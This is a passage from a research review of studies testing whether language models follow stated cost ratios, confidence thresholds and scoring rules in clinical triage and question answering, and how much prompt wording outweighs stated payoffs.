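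Models sometimes score better with free text. In a separate asthma case written for the same project, GPT-5.2 correctly chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 replies when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models chose correctly every time in both formats.

A follow-up on small open models suggests that the format has its effect late in the model's processing. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) could tell from the internal activations whether a patient description was an emergency about equally well in both formats, but the signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. The evidence is only correlational, but it fits Yamin and colleagues' view that a model can recognize an emergency and still handle the decision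 badly.

The labels are also in dispute. The clinician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues did not agree that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department. If the asthma label is wrong, most of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses were defensible advice, and the contrast that motivated the triage study is much weaker. Yamin and colleagues' results on compliance don't depend on whether the physicians were right, because they come from comparing each model's decisions with its own probabilities.

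The yes-or-no format is a more serious limitation for measuring compliance. A model that would normally ask for a glucose reading has to answer immediately, and neither stated cost covers waiting for the result. A service that allowed follow-up questions would need a third cost, for delay, and a model that performs well with two costs might not weigh all three correctly.

Written cases also make the model's task easier. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that even the limited information in tests based on real emergency patients came from physicians' structured notes, whereas patients don't know which details matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their own test lenient because real users leave symptoms out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a system can ask users about omitted symptoms. Both points concern how accurately a model judges risk in practice, not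 whether it follows a stated ratio.

Results from newer models also show why the two questions need separate tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how models responded to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. If the models differed only in their thresholds, the one that under-triaged most often should have over-triaged least often. But Grok 4.1 also over-triaged slightly more often than ChatGPT-5.5 across all the cases (7.3% against 5.3%), so it probably judged urgency less accurately, a problem that even perfect compliance with a stated cost ratio would not correct.

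Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receives patient answers that the researchers wrote in advance. If the opening message also stated the relative costs of false alarms and misses, the test could show whether the model still applies them several turns later, after the patient's answers have changed its estimate of the risk.

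## Do models answer or abstain as a stated scoring rule requires?

A model choosing whether to answer a question faces much the same problem as one choosing whether to refer a patient, but it has to estimate the chance that its own answer is right. Four groups of researchers have put a scoring rule or a threshold in the prompt and checked whether models abstain when it requires, with conflicting results. In one test, ten models answered almost everything, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a correct one. In another, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

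### Printing the rule beside the question

Kalai and colleagues (2025), who proposed stating the scoring rule in each question, also suggest stating the confidence threshold for answering, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the penalty. Exams provide a precedent for stating the rule. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers and explained this in the instructions, so students could work out when a guess was worthwhile.

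Other researchers had already penalized wrong answers, but mostly without informing the model. A larger penalty favors models that abstain more often, so when the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on a number the models couldn't take into account. The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 21% right and 77% wrong, and abstained on 3%. GPT-5-mini got 16% right and 21% wrong, and abstained on 63%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini ranks higher. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

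Kalai and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess. The model abstained on only 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. A stated rule can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, but this one included an explicit instruction to guess, so the model could follow it without considering how confident it was.

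Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They want developers to add stated scoring rules to popular tests like these, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence by comparison. Some researchers now train models to follow a stated confidence threshold, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they use a model, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

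"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the term behavioural calibration for abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below the stated threshold. Researchers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at each threshold, without asking the model for a probability. An overconfident model can fail this check even if it follows the rule exactly, because it overestimates its chance of being right.

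### Four frontier models on factual questions

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the version of the rule that gives credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They report that in all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

Stating the rule also improved scores at a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The table gives the average points per question on this scale.

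| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored below zero on this scale at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so each would have done better by never answering. A score is negative if more than a quarter of the answers given are wrong at the 0.75 threshold, where the penalty is 3, or more than a tenth at the 0.9 threshold, where it is 9. The models therefore answered many questions on which the rule required them to abstain, at least if the rule is applied to their actual chance of being right.

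Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. That may be correct, but they didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the models may instead have ignored the rule.

In the consistency check (last column), the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the first answer stands. Otherwise, the reply becomes "I don't know". Two conflicting answers can't both be right, so on average at most half the answers in such pairs are right, which is too few for a threshold of 0.75. The check improved every model's score at every threshold, even though the prompt had already stated the rule. This suggests that the repeated answers contained information about the models' uncertainty that the models had not used when answering once.

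Without a stated scoring rule, the same check reduced wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct ones, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out, which illustrates why Kalai and colleagues object to plain accuracy as a measure.

### Mistakes under high and low risk

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, varied both the reward and the penalty, so they could detect unnecessary refusals and reckless answers. They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on medical licensing questions (MedQA), general academic questions (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Every question had four options, and refusing always scored 0.

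| Correct | Wrong | Threshold for answering | Average score of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 88.9% | −5.75 |
| 1 | −4 | 80% | −2.75 |
| 4 | −1 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 8 | −1 | 11.1% | 1.25 |

In the two low-risk settings, researchers can judge the model's choices without knowing its confidence. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct, which is above both thresholds, so the model should never refuse. Wu and colleagues added two extreme settings with the same advantage. In one, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0, so the model had no reason to refuse. In the other, a correct answer scored 0 and a wrong one scored -1, so only a completely certain model could answer without expecting a loss.

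On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions when answering could gain them nothing, and they still refused some when even a blind guess was worthwhile. Overconfidence does not easily explain why they answered so often in the first case, because any doubt at all should have made a model refuse.

The models could do the arithmetic needed to compare payoffs. Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a pure gamble among four boxes, written in 100 different wordings, and kept the same points. In the setting with nothing to gain, the refusal rate rose to between 93% and 99%, and the models refused nearly every gamble in the other high-risk settings. In the low-risk settings, six of the nine refusal rates moved closer to zero. The same models had chosen wrongly when they also had to answer a question and judge how likely their answer was to be right.

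#### Splitting the decision into three prompts

Wu and colleagues therefore divided the task into three prompts. The first asked for an answer and didn't mention points. The second showed the model its answer and asked how confident it was. The third gave the model that confidence and the scoring rule, and asked it to compare expected values to decide whether to answer or refuse. The table shows the six models' average score when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8.

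| Questions | Rule not stated | Rule stated in one prompt | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

Stating the scoring rule alone helped little. Splitting the task into three steps, each with its own prompt, helped much more, although on two of the three question sets the average model would still have scored higher by refusing every question. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. Models calculated expected values explicitly far more often when the steps came in separate prompts. Without that calculation, a model could choose wrongly. In one example, a model was 95% confident, and the rule gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 8 for a wrong one. Answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points, but the model refused on the grounds that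 the possible loss outweighed the possible gain.

Two reasoning models showed the same pattern on GPQA. With a penalty of 8, stating the rule barely changed o3-mini's score (−1.69 without the rule, −1.74 with it), while using three prompts raised it to −0.52. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68 without the rule, −1.41 with it and −0.23 with three prompts.

Some of this gain came from refusing almost everything. GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA with three prompts and a penalty of 8, but −1.12 with a penalty of 4, although the smaller penalty should make a good score easier. GPT-4o probably reported a confidence between 80% and 89% for most of its answers, which is above the threshold for a penalty of 4 but below the threshold for a penalty of 8, so it answered most questions with the smaller penalty and refused most with the larger one. Its accuracy on these questions was only about 52%. It probably followed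 the rule in both cases, but its overconfidence lowered its score when the penalty was 4.

In the low-risk settings, splitting the task slightly lowered the average score because the models kept refusing questions they should have answered. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse whenever a blind guess is worth making. This works only because the user has already worked out whether to guess, which is the step the models get wrong.

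### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang and colleagues call their test of penalties, described earlier, RiskEval. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and two reasoning models. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Most of the models got most of the Humanity's Last Exam questions wrong. Penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold for answering ranged from 9% to 99%.

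Abstention hardly changed over this range. Wang and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made no real difference either.

To see how many points this lost the models, the researchers replaced the models' choices with a fixed rule of answering only if the stated confidence was above the threshold. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores to the size of the penalty, and abstaining on every question would score 0.

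| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit stated confidence | Score, model's choices | Score, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

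The fixed rule improved the score of all ten models and removed between 40% and 99% of the loss. The part it removed came from models not acting on their stated confidence, and the rest came from misplaced confidence. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss came from not acting on its stated confidence. It reported about 50% confidence on average but kept answering when the rule required at least 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more from misplaced confidence (0.46) than from ignoring its stated confidence (0.31).

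The third column can mislead for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest agreement, but mainly because it was so often nearly certain that answering looked correct given its own confidence. The fixed rule helped mainly by making the models abstain more often. None of the ten reached a positive score with it, so on these questions never answering would have beaten every model, with or without the rule.

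### Abstaining at an instructed threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, reports a much clearer response. The researchers converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to a four-option multiple-choice format and used them in four phases.

In the first phase, the model had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, calibrated against its accuracy on another 1,000 questions. They also asked it separately to rate its confidence in words, and took both measurements before giving it the option to abstain.

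The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining, but no threshold for choosing it. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase was a far better predictor of which questions it would skip than question difficulty or subject matter. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

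The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B was confident and 25 on which it was not, and calculated the difference between its average internal activations on the two sets. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference reflected confidence and not whether it knew the answer. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of them. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 67% when they lowered its confidence and 7% when they raised it. As noted earlier, two-thirds of this effect came from the change in confidence. About a quarter came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

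These experiments show that confidence can drive the choice, but a model that always used its own threshold would produce the same results. Only the fourth phase tests whether the model follows a stated threshold. The prompt told the model to rate its chance of being right without printing the number, to answer if the rating was above the stated threshold, and otherwise to choose the option of asking an all-knowing model for help. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

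GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its choices about as strongly as its own confidence did. But it didn't switch at the right place. The fitted curve puts the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at roughly

1.8 × confidence − 97.6 (both in percent)

At a confidence of 80% this comes to about 46%, whereas a compliant model would switch at 80%. The change was also gradual. For questions on which GPT-4o was 80% confident, the curve implies these rates of abstention:

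| Stated threshold | GPT-4o abstains | Rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | Never abstain |
| 50% | 53% | Never abstain |
| 70% | 68% | Never abstain |
| 90% | 80% | Always abstain |

GPT-4o responded to the instruction but still broke it often, mostly by abstaining when it should have answered. The models in RiskEval instead answered when they should have abstained. A model that treated its confidence and the threshold as numbers on the same scale would have a weight of 1 on confidence. The weight was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma.

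The size of the error depends on which probability is taken as the model's belief. The corrected probability correlated only weakly (0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence the models expressed in words, and each helped to predict abstention when the other was known. A model could therefore be applying the stated threshold to a belief that neither measure fully captures, and doing so more accurately than the table suggests.

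The researchers also made choices that favoured a clear result. They dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. When they first gave Gemma the threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and on only 34% above that. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that led Gemma to always abstain at a threshold of 100%. These choices were reasonable for studying how confidence controls abstention once abstention occurs, but the results don't show how often an ordinary user's instruction would work.

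### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Questions | What the prompt stated | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Short facts, free answers | Credit for abstaining | More abstention, but too little at high thresholds |
| Wu and colleagues | Exam questions, four options | Points for each outcome | Weak, unless split into three prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Easy to very hard exam questions | Penalty for a wrong answer | Almost none |
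| Kumaran and colleagues | Short facts, four options | A threshold | Clear but gradual, with too much abstention by GPT-4o |

The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Kumaran and colleagues left out a model that rarely abstained, but the models they kept were no more advanced than those in RiskEval, and the two studies share several model families. GPT-4o gives the closest comparison, because Kumaran's and Wu's teams both tested it. When Wu and colleagues stated a penalty of 8, which means a threshold of 89%, its score on GPQA rose only from −3.34 to −3.21, so it probably refused only a few percent of the questions. When Kumaran and colleagues set a threshold of 90%, it abstained on most questions, even those on which it was fairly confident.

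Difficulty can't directly explain this either. GPT-4o got 64% of the multiple-choice SimpleQA questions right and about 52% of the GPQA questions, so it should have abstained more on GPQA. The kind of question may still matter. A model may detect that it lacks a fact, such as the year somebody became vice president. But it can work through a science problem step by step, and the finished argument may make even a wrong answer look sound. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. Models' stated confidence was less well calibrated when they were first shown both their reasoning and their answer than when they were shown the answer alone. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single number with no written reasoning.

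The prompts differ in how much they leave the model to work out. With a penalty of 9, the model has to calculate that it needs 90% confidence to answer, estimate its confidence, and compare the two. Kumaran and colleagues gave it the 90% threshold and told it to make the comparison. They also made abstaining more appealing, since it meant asking an expert instead of giving up. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to use their confidence, but it named no threshold. That sentence failed, but one that stated a threshold might have worked. However, Gemma did not follow an explicit threshold until the researchers found a wording that worked.

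The studies also measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues test whether models become more likely to abstain as the threshold rises, and a model can pass that test while switching 34 percentage points too early. Kalai and colleagues count points, which an overconfident model loses even if it follows the rule. Their results are compatible, because a model can respond to the threshold and still answer far too often to earn a positive score. The difference in measures can't explain the RiskEval results, because those models abstained on a nearly constant share of questions, which is a failure to respond by any of these measures.

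All of the models in the four studies were available by early 2026. In the triage and screening tests, the newer GPT models followed stated costs and thresholds more closely than weaker models did. They may also be better at abstaining, but this isn't certain because estimating the chance that one's own answer is wrong differs from estimating a patient's risk.

The wording of the prompt looks like the most important difference. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions when a prompt without numbers urged it to be careful, but apparently on only a few percent when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was eight times the reward for a correct one. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and no study has given the same models the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Still, models may react more to the tone of an instruction than to the payoffs in it.

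## Does the wording of the prompt matter more than the payoff it states?

In small open models, wording matters far more than the stated payoff. Moon compared the two on the same questions, using twelve checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 families. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, in the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used with frontier models. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

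At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention on 500 trivia questions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

| Average abstention | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

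A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show by itself that models are following the stated rule. Models declined nine questions in ten under the strict 75% threshold with the extra line, but they declined just as many under a lenient rule and more than half with no rule at all.

Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds, when it should have risen. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint abstained on 12% of questions with no rule, 80% at the 50% threshold and 68% at the 90% threshold, so adding a rule greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold reduced it.

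### Could the models still be complying?

With the extra line, abstention had little room to rise because it was already 93% at the lowest threshold. Moon acknowledges this ceiling, but it can't explain the results from prompts without the line. It also doesn't explain the results for four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With the line, these models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

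A compliant model would also produce a flat rate if it estimated that nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when forced to answer those 483 it got only 32% right. Such low estimates would be roughly accurate on average, but not for every question. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used known results to convert its replies into calibrated probabilities. On average, 46% of questions then had a probability above 50%, and the models' answers to those were right 71% of the time. The models had information that would have justified answering many more questions, but a model that didn't use it could still have been following the rule given its own estimates.

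The reversals described earlier, in which a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a stricter one, are harder to justify. Moon compared each model's decisions on 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint reversed itself on 40% of the questions, and the average across the twelve checkpoints was 13.5%. The OLMo 2 checkpoints had the lowest rates, at 1.4% to 2.5%, but they answered about 95% of questions regardless of the threshold, so they had few chances to reverse.

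The stated threshold may change the model's confidence, in which case two seemingly inconsistent choices could both comply with the rule. The experiment can't rule this out, but the change would sometimes have to be large. If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold and answers it at 90%, its confidence must have risen by more than 40 points for both choices to comply. For a reversal between 95% and 99%, a rise of just over 4 points would be enough.

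Noise could also have changed close decisions. When Moon sampled responses from the final OLMo 3 checkpoint with some randomness, five times per prompt, the model made the same decision all five times on only 45 of 100 questions, so evidently many of its decisions were close.

### One threshold in several wordings

Moon also kept the threshold at 75% and changed the rest of the prompt.

| Prompt | Average abstention |
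|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| The same, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| The same, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Points for each outcome: 1 if correct, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Threshold and points together: 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, 0.75 for "I don't know" | 35% |
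| No threshold: reply "I don't know" if you don't know | 55% |

The first six prompts require the same choices but produced abstention rates from 9% to 91%. The last prompt states no threshold, yet it led to more abstention than five of the six prompts that state one.

The "I abstain" line both restricts the length of the reply and supplies words for declining. Restricting the length alone reduced abstention, so the supplied words more likely caused the increase. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that lists points for each outcome also supplies the words "I don't know" and raised abstention by only 4 percentage points.

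Wording also matters for Gemma 3 27B, a somewhat larger model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, only 13 of the 20 prompt paraphrases led it to abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own chance of being right. To remove that difficulty, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own earlier answers, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule. The model only had to compare the stated probability with the threshold, then give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, for example, it should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75% or 90%.

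Most checkpoints barely did so. On the scale described earlier, where 0 means no response to the threshold and 1 means a perfect step, the average was 0.037. Moon also fitted the probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to give the answer or abstain:

| Final checkpoint | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 | 40% | 55% | 62% |
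| Tulu 3 | 11% | 7% | 5% |

OLMo 3's switching point rose by 13 points when it should have risen by 40. Tulu 3's fell, so a stricter rule made it more likely to give the answer, although its switching points are extrapolated below 20%, the lowest probability tested. OLMo 2's choices hardly changed with the stated probability, so its switching points mean little.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were the only two families whose choices also depended on the model's own assessment of the answer. OLMo 3's choices depended mostly on the printed probability, so its results are the best evidence here that a small model can be given a probability and still not apply the threshold to it.

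Including a real answer seems to be part of the problem. When Moon left out the question and answer and gave only the numbers, the average response rose to 0.18, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues' models also chose better in a pure gamble than in an exam with the same points.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters), did use the supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though Moon tested them on only 20 questions. When they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. Overconfidence alone does not seem to explain these small increases. Both models usually reported at least 90% confidence, and a model acting on that confidence would keep the same decision as the threshold rose, but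 it would also rarely abstain at any of these thresholds. With the line in place, Qwen3-14B declined about 65% of the questions and Phi-4 about 40%.

### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the payoffs over a much wider range. Its main tests used GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning (though the appendix lists GPT-5.5's identifier) and 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The prompt stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and the model had to report its confidence. If it answered "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

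If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and abstaining earns g, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct exceeds (1 + g)/2. This threshold is 60% when g is 0.2 and 90% when g is 0.8. The table also includes three prompts in which one of the payoffs is 100 times as large.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
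| 1 | −1 | No reward stated | 50% | 85% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | About 75% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | About 43% |

Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining influences the model far more than the penalty for errors does. Multiplying the penalty by 100 raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to 99.4%, but had no visible effect on the model's behavior. Multiplying the reward by 100, to 40 points, had a large effect. The model should then have abstained every time, since no answer could earn more than 1 point, but it still answered some questions.

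Within the ordinary range, the size of the reward had little effect. Offering 0.2 points for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, and raising the offer to 0.8 reduced it by only 4 more percentage points. Moon interprets these results to mean that whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than how much it offers. This would also explain why raising the threshold had so little effect on the small models, since the threshold in their prompts was the reward for abstaining.

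A drop of 4 points is also no larger than the drop caused by a change that should have no effect. When Zong and colleagues multiplied all three payoffs by ten, the share of questions answered fell from 69% to 64%, even though the threshold stayed at 70%. Multiplying them by 100 or 1,000 had smaller effects, so the model wasn't simply reacting to larger numbers.

Changes in wording had larger effects than most changes in payoffs. With the payoffs unchanged, adding five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, lowered the share of questions answered from 69% to 56%. Also removing the request for a confidence estimate lowered it to 25%. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" if the model truly didn't know, with no payoffs, had very different effects on different models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite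 70%, and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

The additional abstentions fell disproportionately on answers that would have been wrong. With the payoffs and the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right. Without the principles, it withheld 48% of the wrong answers and gave 90% of the right ones. Changing the wording can therefore reduce false answers, but it won't reliably hold a model to a particular confidence threshold, such as 90%.

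### Removing the correct option

When a multiple-choice question has no correct option, a model that loses points for wrong answers should abstain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions. A correct answer would have earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. To make sure the models could solve the questions, Kim and Jung counted only those that a model had answered correctly in three earlier runs with all the options present.

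They also compared three instructions: choose whatever maximizes the expected score, abstain if unsure, and abstain if none of the choices is correct. The table shows how often models picked one of the remaining wrong options. The first three columns of figures use the third instruction, and the last two use a penalty of 1.

| Model | Lose 0.5 | Lose 1 | Lose 2 | "Maximize score" | "If unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
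| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10% | 9% | 10% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 13% | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28% | 28% | 27% | 41% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47% | 46% | 46% | 76% | 65% |

The instruction clearly mattered more than the penalty, but the lack of response to the penalty is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it seems. Under the three penalties, a model should answer only if its confidence in an option exceeds 11%, 20% or 33%. A model that notices the correct answer is missing should therefore abstain at all three, and one that is convinced a listed option is correct should answer at all three. Only a model with confidence between 11% and 33% should change its choice as the penalty rises, and easy mathematics questions probably produce few such cases.

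The instructions differ in content as well as style. Telling a model what to do if no choice is correct suggests that this may happen, so even a model that follows the payoffs perfectly could reasonably assign a higher probability to all the options being wrong.

Some replies show how the wrong choices came about. In one, GPT-5-mini correctly calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582, found that this wasn't an option, and picked 1.618 as the closest. In another, it found the right answer to a problem about graphs, saw that it wasn't listed, and concluded that the question must have meant a related problem whose answer was listed. The second reply may reflect a mistaken belief about which option would count as correct, rather than a mistake in applying the penalty.

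### Evidence on frontier models

Most of the evidence that wording outweighs payoffs comes from small open models, and the finding may not hold for the strongest ones. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, under the same wording that Moon used. When the threshold rose from 75% to 90% on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, the final small checkpoints' abstention rates changed by between -3 and +1.5 percentage points. Smolin and Wilder's results for screening decisions also suggest that switching between equivalent wordings affects stronger models less.

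Tests on newer models usually leave out one of the two comparisons. Kim and Jung found that GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had previously solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%, but they tested these models with only one penalty and one instruction. I-CALM varied both the payoffs and the wording, but it used smaller, cheaper models, unless the model identifier in its appendix is correct.

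Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at high reasoning effort on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question included an option to abstain, and the prompts stated no payoffs. When the correct answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained in 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra abstained in 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points. The rise was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

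These models received the same prompts, so the differences between them come from their defaults. A test at a single strict threshold could easily make Astra look more compliant than Terra even if the threshold affected neither model's choices.

### What a robust test has to vary

A test should state each threshold in several equivalent wordings and compare how much abstention changes with the threshold to how much it changes with the wording alone. In Moon's experiment, abstention varied by 25 points across the four wordings of the 75% rule, without any extra line. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by 5.5 points, in the wrong direction.

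Studies need to vary the reply format separately. When Kim and Jung told models to answer without explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked a wrong option on 70% of the questions it could solve, up from 14%. GPT-5-mini, which can reason before it replies, stayed at 13%.

The available options also matter. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, then chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 20 points. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One reply included the explanation that the word would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty.

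When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined, so they had some relevant knowledge despite being unsure. Whether they should have abstained depends on the payoffs, which the prompts did not state. Declining these questions would have been reasonable if the payoffs called for at least 75% confidence to answer, but not if they called for 50%. The extra option had little effect on questions with four choices, so a result from one format may not carry over to another.

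The order of the options can also influence the choice, as it does with lotteries, although Ling and colleagues found that moving the "Unknown" option made little difference. Moon presented the options of answering and abstaining in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging cancels a preference for the first or second option, but a model with such a preference still appears less responsive to the threshold than it would without one. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order separately.

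Finally, the results depend on what counts as an abstention. Moon used a language model to judge whether each reply attempted an answer, and compared it with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model matched carefully checked labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. The difference was greatest for models that avoid a question without saying so. For a reasoning version of OLMo 3, the language model counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program 1%.

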